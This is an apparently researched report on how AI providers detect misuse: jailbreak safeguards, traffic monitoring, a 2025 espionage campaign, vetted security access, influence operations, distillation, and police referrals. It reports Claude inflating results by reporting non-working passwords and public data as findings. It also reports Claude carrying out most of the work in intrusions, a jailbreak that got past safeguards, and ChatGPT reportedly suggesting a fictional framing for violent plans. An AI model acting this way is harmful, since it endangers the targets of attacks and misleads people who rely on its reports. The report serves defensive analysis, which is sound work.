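Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on many requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Within about three weeks of the launch, the US government had placed export controls on the model because of a jailbreak technique, and Anthropic had suspended access and then restored it. The outside testing was evidently weaker evidence of the safeguards' strength than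 it seemed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

### Accounts and traffic over time

An attack may consist of hundreds of requests that each look ordinary, so the second layer of monitoring is to review an account's activity over days or weeks. Reviewers can look at how fast the account sends requests, how many outside systems it touches, and whether its behaviour has changed. If a bank's programmers have used Claude for a year to fix payment software, and one night their account starts scanning a foreign ministry's network, the most likely explanation is that somebody has stolen a password.

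Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. This monitoring requires keeping past requests for comparison. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic for 30 days. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

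The third layer is the analysis of traffic as a whole. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, which lets its staff study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that are too small, since they might identify someone. Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

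Clio can find misuse that nobody has written a classifier for. It once found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation would have stood out. It also helped Anthropic find its classifiers' mistakes, including ordinary programming questions about networks and web scraping that had been wrongly flagged as hacking. But Clio's privacy protection makes rare harms harder to find. If only two people are doing something dangerous, their conversations may form a group so small that Clio discards it.

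### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the clearest public example of a pattern revealing an attacker. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used the programming agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

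Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent 1–4 hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent 2–10 minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. In another, Claude spent 2–6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5–20 minutes deciding what to take.

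Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the tools were open-source programs that professional testers also use.

Each request looked legitimate by itself. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. A company running an automated test of its own network might send requests just as fast, so speed can justify a closer look but can't prove an attack.

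Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign reached, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. The report doesn't include the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't tell whether detection took days or months, but some break-ins succeeded before then.

Several security researchers were unimpressed by the report. When a company exposes a hacking group, it usually publishes technical indicators, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of files, so that other organisations can search their systems for the same intruder. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing none. Others doubted that Claude could have worked so independently. Anthropic also had to correct an early statement that the group had sent thousands of requests per second.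 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

The missing indicators are a serious fault, because without them nobody else can check that the group was Chinese or that the break-ins happened as described. The estimate of Claude's share of the work is easier to believe, since Anthropic had the requests and the answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its models as powerful, and its report recommends using AI for defence, but few companies would invent a story in which their own product helped spies break into government agencies.

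### One model with two sets of safeguards

Stricter monitoring might have caught the group sooner, but it would also have interrupted more defenders, whose work produces similar patterns. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by collecting more information about their customers.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave a small group of defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Access is now broader. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, explains that the two share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for security and biology. Organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

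Most users would notice little difference between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on one test of scientific work. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards activate. It reports only the Mythos score for its two security tests.

Security teams apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026:

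| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

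Each higher tier requires stronger evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs something like a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. The US government takes part in the review for Specialized Access. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

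OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes the tiers that OpenAI added later. Individuals can verify their identity, businesses can request access for a team, and both can get more access by providing further proof that they are defenders. As at Anthropic, approved users must still follow the rules. OpenAI forbids them to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

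Anthropic mostly changes the safeguards around one model, while OpenAI has offered separate versions to approved users, starting with GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI also gave that version to the US and British governments' AI institutes so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. The result is much the same for applicants, since both companies decide how much to trust a customer and then block less.

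### What vetting can establish

Vetting can show that a firm exists, that the applicant works there, and that others in the industry know the firm's work. These facts come from sources outside the AI company's own records, such as company registers, certification bodies and public lists of security flaws. Anthropic asks applicants for evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

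Vetting can't show that the owner of a particular server agreed to a particular test. An in-house testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it makes this general promise before it has chosen most of its targets. The promise is still more credible than the same statement from a stranger, because a registered firm that lies can lose its access, clients and accreditation, and the police can locate it.

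An honest firm can also lose control of its account, so Anthropic makes organisations declare that they have certain protections. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication and replace their *API keys* (the codes that software uses to log in) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, that tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks on staff, which may stop some dishonest employees.

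These protections matter more for approved accounts than for ordinary ones. Approval selects for honest professionals, so misuse should be rare in this group, and the company can therefore relax its classifiers for them. But a thief who gets into an approved account can use a model that refuses much less, so each missed intrusion can do more damage. The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of passwords that can be stolen.

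### Who can't get in

Independent testers have the most obvious complaint. A freelancer can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, which is reserved for organisations, even if their whole job is breaking into clients' systems with permission. A small firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and produce a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A new firm can't meet those conditions, however good its people are. Work for clients needs separate approval on top of the tier.

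Approval can be quick for people with a public record of security work. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. It concludes that the early approvals favoured people with published research, conference talks or credit for named flaws. One researcher's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that approval will be hard to get for people without that record, such as a hospital technician who has defended the same network for 15 years and never published anything.

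Anthropic says it expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. These applicants can reapply after seven days and use the ordinary models meanwhile, so a wrong refusal harms them less than a closed card account harms a shop. The harm will grow if the restricted models become necessary for competitive security work.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. By early June, Anthropic had opened access to more than 200 companies and governments. The companies that decide who gets access also have products to sell. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 was available inside Claude Security, Anthropic's own product. A security vendor that wants to build something similar on Mythos therefore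 needs a competitor's permission. Nothing in the published rules suggests that Anthropic has abused this position, but an outside appeals body would make the company easier to trust.

### Customers whose requests nobody keeps

Many businesses pay for *zero data retention*, under which the AI company doesn't store their requests after answering them. A law firm may want this because it has promised its clients confidentiality, and a bank because it may have to control who sees certain information. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can go back over an account's last two weeks, the kind of review needed for a campaign like the one in 2025.

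Both companies have tried to limit this gap for their most capable models. OpenAI has said it may restrict its permissive security models further where it can't see the requests, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Anthropic has its 30-day rule, but eligible security customers who already have zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement is ready. For now, some customers with the fewest safeguards therefore also leave no stored requests to review, and Anthropic relies on having vetted them.

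The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the requests in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse there, but its employees don't review what the software flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that many customers already have staff cleared to read such material. More than 100 companies helped with the design, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important.

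Having the customer review the warnings should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's password, because the bank is a victim and wants to know. It would work less well if the customer itself were dishonest, since the reviewers would work for the suspect. That risk is probably acceptable with a large bank, but it would be too high with a company that registered last year and has an owner nobody can identify.

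### Requests that arrive through another company

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their clouds, so the record may be split between two companies. Anthropic says Amazon's service, Bedrock, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety warnings, which the verification programme normally requires, so Bedrock customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention. On one of Google's platforms, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use.

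When a smaller reseller sends all its users' requests through one account, Anthropic can read every request and still not know which came from the same person. If a company sells a programming app built on Claude to 50,000 people this way, a review of its account would mix one attacker's requests with those of 49,999 ordinary programmers. The company may know its users better, or it may have only their email addresses.

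Anthropic's rules for approved security firms deal with this by limiting what the firms' customers can do. A firm may use the restricted model on a client's behalf if its own staff run the model and review everything the client receives. It may also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers type their own requests. Under these rules, only people working for firms Anthropic has vetted can instruct the model.

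### Open-weight models

None of this applies to an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The user runs the model on their own computers, so the developer receives no requests and has no account to review or close. Any classifier runs only if the user wants it to. A user with some skill can also retrain the model to refuse less, and the developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

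A cloud company may rent out the computers, but it would be limited to counting chips and hours, and a hacking campaign might need only a few servers. On a machine the user owns, there may be no third party who sees anything.

How much this weakens the closed services depends on how good the open models are. If an open model could do everything Mythos does, an attacker would lose almost nothing when Anthropic refused an application, and defenders would go through vetting for very little benefit. If the open models are some months behind, the restriction delays attackers by about that long, and defenders with early access can use the time to find and fix flaws.

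The best argument for Project Glasswing is that it gives defenders a head start, but that depends on the fixes reaching the people who use the software. A large software company can find a flaw and send out a fix within days. A hospital may run the faulty version for years because it can't easily shut down the equipment that uses it. In that time, attackers may get an open model that can find the same flaw, and the hospital will have gained little from the head start.

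## AI services, influence campaigns and bulk copying

A request to polish an article about the war between the United States and Iran attracts less attention than a request to break into a server, because it looks like ordinary editing and nearly always is. But if an Iranian propagandist publishes the article under an invented journalist's name, readers will trust it more than they would if they knew its origin. A competitor can also harm the company that runs an AI service by asking it ordinary questions and using millions of the answers to train a rival model.

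A classifier that scores one exchange at a time has little evidence for detecting either influence campaigns or bulk copying. AI companies have caught both anyway. In the best-documented examples, influence operators exposed themselves through carelessness, and copying was visible as a pattern across thousands of accounts.

### A false research centre and seven false journalists

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned. It called the Russian operation Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

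The Russian operators apparently controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its real employees worked under an invented leader, "Mia Clark". According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, OpenAI believes the employees did their research in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. The centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research, as Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. Anyone who checked those articles for errors could have found none.

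The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a recording that spread during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial.

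The story that spread furthest began in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera. He was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet repeated the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

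The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names at roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, Antoniuk notes. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read or answered.

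OpenAI rates such campaigns on the six-point Breakout Scale. A campaign scores 1 if it stays within one community or platform and 6 if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Most of the campaigns OpenAI has found score 1 or 2. It gave the Russian operation a 5, the first it has given, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2. The scale measures how far a story spreads, which may have little to do with how many people believe it. Not all of an outlet's 2 million followers read the article, and Johnson writes that the Iranian stories often drew few comments or reactions.

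### How OpenAI identified the operators

Some of the evidence was routine. The Russian accounts wrote mainly in Russian, the Iranian ones mainly in Persian, and both groups connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so a student there who wants homework help also has to use a VPN. These signals could help OpenAI work out where an account came from, but not whether it belonged to a propagandist.

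The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for an unnamed superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The progress reports discussed wages and whom to hire or fire, so OpenAI concluded that the operators ran the Social Research Center and were not merely watching it. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators wanted to do less work and that this "helped get them caught".

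OpenAI had been similarly lucky in 2025, when it found a performance review that members of a China-linked operation had written with ChatGPT. The review described how they had set the operation up, and it closely matched the behaviour OpenAI observed on social media, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

Those who run a control point rarely see a written statement of purpose from the people they are looking for. If the Russians had written their reports in an ordinary word processor, OpenAI would have had only some scripts and invented documents, which a novelist might also request for legitimate work.

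The progress reports were also unreliable. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of success "cannot be taken at face value". It therefore looked for confirmation in press articles, fact-checks and official denials. These show that a school in Peru held an event and that a Polish politician reacted, but they don't show who emailed the school. The public evidence for that is still mainly the operators' own claim. The high rating was based largely on the politician's reaction, so it is less certain than it looks. The evidence for the fake documents and audio scripts is stronger, because the operators made them with OpenAI's own service.

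OpenAI also considered whether the operators belonged to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, and claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to it, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But people who exaggerate to their bosses might claim credit for another group's stunts, and OpenAI did not reach a conclusion.

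Lautman reports that in July 2026 the outside research group INPACT announced that it had found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices were tied to a man coordinating Politology's work in the Central African Republic. INPACT did not establish a connection with Dark Clark. But an AI company can compare an invoice with its own billing records, which is much easier than guessing from prompts who the customer is.

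### Copying Claude

*Distillation* means training a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

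| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites for the developer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, plus timing that matched its public product plans |

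The average comes to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Many of the prompts were also unremarkable. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. This prompt became suspicious because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

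An honest company's traffic can also be repetitive and linked, for example when 300 employees use a standard prompt and one company card pays for their accounts. But an honest company has no need to open those accounts under false names, so false identities are important evidence alongside the repetition.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the developers used proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Closing all its accounts would stop the copying for a while, but it would also cut off those customers, who may not have known how the service got its access.

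The case against MiniMax was unusually detailed because Anthropic noticed the copying before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. In some of the cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic described the metadata but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching.

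### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have answered the February accusation publicly. When Anthropic accused Alibaba of the same thing in June, Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but how common it is doesn't explain the fraudulent accounts.

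Fortune (2026) set the accusation beside Anthropic's September 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The agreement is a fair reason to doubt Anthropic's standing to complain about copying, but it has no bearing on whether the alleged copying took place.

Anthropic's wider argument needs more scrutiny. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on copied abilities, and that people therefore misread this progress as proof that export controls on chips don't work. It supports those controls and competes with the companies it accuses. A count of exchanges measures how much a developer took, but not how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the public disclosures don't measure how much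 distillation matters to China's AI industry. The clearest test would compare the same model trained with and without Claude's answers, and the accused developers are in the best position to run it.

The evidence of large-scale copying has strengthened since February. On 8 September, three US security agencies joined the accusations in an advisory that names the three developers, Alibaba and two others (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies have their own sources, although they may also have relied on what the AI companies told them.

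The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than nine times the total it had reported for all three developers in February. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each. That rate is far easier to notice than the earlier average, but when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. False accounts are more like the spammers' domain names than their banks, because they are cheap and quick to replace.

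### Why copying leaves more evidence than propaganda

Copying a model requires many of its answers, and each one passes through the provider's computers. The copier can slow down or split requests among more accounts, but a slower campaign yields less training data. The evidence in the provider's records therefore grows with the harm.

A propagandist needs very little text. A hundred articles by seven invented journalists over 15 months is about one article per journalist per month, a slow pace for a real freelancer. Any harm the articles did occurred on other companies' websites. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI did not solve the propagandist's main problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

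The editors solved that problem for the Iranian operation. They were also better placed than OpenAI to discover that the journalists were fake, since an editor can ask a new contributor for a video call or phone a previous employer. Similarly, a school in Lima could have called the education authority to ask whether an email was genuine. These checks are practical for someone who handles a few new contacts a week, but OpenAI can't make them for every user who wants help with an article.

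High volume does not always help the provider detect harm either. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic had all the messages, but the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. A companion app whose customers know they are talking to a machine could generate just as many messages. The difference was what the studio told its customers, which anyone could read in the apps' advertising.

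### Sharing evidence and its cost in privacy

An AI company can see a campaign's drafts, a social media platform can see the accounts that post them, and the people whose names the campaign borrows know that they never agreed to take part. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations. None had heard of it, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Anyone who emailed one of the three would have learned that they had never agreed to be listed.

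Sharing also helps when one actor uses several AI companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had already exposed. It came back and tried to make videos with other companies' tools. The three US agencies say that Chinese developers spread their requests across providers so that no single company sees the whole pattern. If four companies each see a quarter of a campaign, each may think it too small to investigate until they share what they found.

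The effect on privacy depends heavily on what AI companies share with each other. The web address of a fraudulent dating app reveals almost nothing about anyone else. But thousands of people may share the internet address of a VPN server, including Iranians and Russians who use it to get around censorship. If several AI companies block that address, all those people lose access to their services. When one company lists an address by mistake, the others repeat the mistake, as with Mastercard's list of expelled merchants.

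Conversations are the most revealing. The Russian progress reports covered the pay and dismissal of Latin American employees who had apparently done nothing wrong and could lose their reputations if their names got out. The copying investigations also exposed bystanders. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, many of whom had never chosen to send anything to Anthropic.

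The investigators' methods would also work on people who deserve protection, since a company that can trace a false account to a particular researcher at DeepSeek can probably trace one to a dissident. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It argues, probably correctly, that AI companies can see threats that governments can't, but this means a private company is doing something close to intelligence work on its customers.

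Users may already be uneasy about who reads their chats. Citing leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT prompts, some very personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Catching propagandists is a better reason to read someone's messages, but users cannot easily check why theirs were read.

A sensible limit would be for companies to share narrow technical facts freely, but conversations only for a specific investigation. A company that receives a tip should also find evidence in its own records before it closes an account. This would be slower than a shared blacklist and would miss some campaigns, but two companies would have to accept a wrong accusation before an account was closed.

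### Counting what companies missed

A company can report only the campaigns it caught, and it chooses which of those to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. OpenAI concludes there that operations that get stories into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, but all 30 operations used OpenAI's models and got caught, so careful operators are probably underrepresented.

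Companies also have reasons to publish some findings more readily than others. They look more vigilant when they report stopping a spy than when they report a campaign they overlooked for a year. But they don't always act on this incentive. When OpenAI reported a Chinese campaign that spread false claims about leaks of ChatGPT users' data, it gave the campaign the lowest possible rating for impact, even though OpenAI was itself the target.

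The Iranian articles began 15 months before OpenAI announced its bans. The US agencies date the copying to at least late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's February disclosure. The companies may have noticed earlier and kept watching, but outsiders can't know unless the companies publish the dates of first detection.

Ecologists have a method that could help estimate the number of missed campaigns. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. Suppose OpenAI finds 30 campaigns that used ChatGPT, and outside researchers working separately find 20, of which 6 are also on OpenAI's list. OpenAI has then caught 6 of the researchers' 20, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all campaigns, the total is:

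30 × 20 / 6 = 100

The two lists together contain 44 different campaigns, so 56 would remain undiscovered. The true number could well be higher, because careless operators are easier for everyone to find, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The overlap also grows if the researchers tell OpenAI about a campaign and OpenAI adds it to its own list, which makes OpenAI appear to miss fewer campaigns than it does. Companies and researchers can share tips and still make the estimate, as long as they record which campaigns each found on its own.

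Companies could measure more directly how well they detect copying. Anthropic already hires testers to attack its classifiers, and it could hire a team to open 1,000 false accounts and collect answers at different speeds. The company could then publish how many of the accounts it caught and how long that took. A similar test for influence campaigns would be harder to justify, because a realistic one would have to deceive real editors and their readers.

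## Threats in chatbot conversations and referral to the police

If a teenager tells ChatGPT that he wants to burn his school down, OpenAI has the whole conversation but may not know whether he is planning a fire, writing a thriller or angry about an exam. His mother might know that he says such things every week, or the police might know that he has already set one fire, but neither fact is in the chat.

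OpenAI can refuse to help a user, close their account or tell the police. The police can find out much more than OpenAI can, but they can also do a harmless person much more damage than a refusal would.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

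O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for referral to the police.

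The shooter also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The ban had made her harder to watch, because OpenAI no longer received messages from the banned account and didn't know the other one was hers.

British Columbia's government gives a different account in a lawsuit announced on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the claim. If it is true, OpenAI's staff understood the danger well enough and the failure was in management's decision. Otherwise, either the threshold for referral was too high or the chats didn't reveal enough.

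The chats might settle this, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the province. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that the shooter had presented violent scenarios as fiction, and that ChatGPT had suggested doing so. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. If Mother Jones is right, a reviewer would have needed to read ChatGPT's replies to learn that it had suggested the fictional framing. Novelists also explain violent requests as fiction, and nearly all of them are telling the truth.

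### How OpenAI decides on a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process. Classifiers and other automated tools flag a conversation or account. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismisses the case, bans the user or passes it on. A small number of cases are investigated further using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal a ban, but the post mentions no way to contest a referral.

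OpenAI's earlier threshold for referring users to the police was "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. OpenAI did not refer users who seemed likely to harm only themselves, citing their privacy.

The two thresholds sound similar. The main change is that reviewers no longer need to see that a user has mentioned a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened the criteria several months before the letter, and that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now.

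That is believable, but it is easy to say about an account whose owner is now known to have been dangerous. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported in March that Solomon had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted the company to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. That review would be a better test because it would show how many other people OpenAI would have referred to the police under the looser criteria, and presumably most of those people never hurt anyone.

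The police can also approach OpenAI first. Its policy on government requests allows it to release data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The wording resembles an exception in the US Stored Communications Act of 1986, which permits online companies to disclose messages in such an emergency but doesn't require them to. American AI companies therefore have considerable freedom to set their thresholds for disclosure.

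### How many people this affects

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Most people in such distress don't threaten anyone else, and OpenAI gave no similar figure for threats against others.

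OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or fewer than one for every million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't give a figure for any earlier quarter. It also didn't disclose which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests.

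OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per month as the referrals over violence. US law requires companies to report child abuse images they find, and software can recognise copies of known images. There is no comparable collection of known threats, because the same sentence can be a joke or a plan depending on who writes it.

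OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to including referral counts by country. The most useful figure would be the number of referred people whom the police found harmless, but OpenAI can learn that only if the police tell it.

### An arrest in Brazil

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It cites two news reports, one of them about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had talked to ChatGPT over about two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. State police arrested the farmer on 19 June 2026, three days after the ministry passed them the case.

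The police believed the man planned to act by 20 June. According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, an officer said that everything OpenAI had reported proved correct when police reached his home. They found items including four bottles of unidentified substances. The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

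He spent 54 days in custody. A court then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. As of 20 September, the authorities had not charged him, and the investigation was continuing.

The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for almost two months over something he would never have done. If the police step in early enough, a real plot and an empty threat can both end with nobody hurt. Other evidence, such as what was in the bottles, can help tell them apart, but some cases will stay uncertain.

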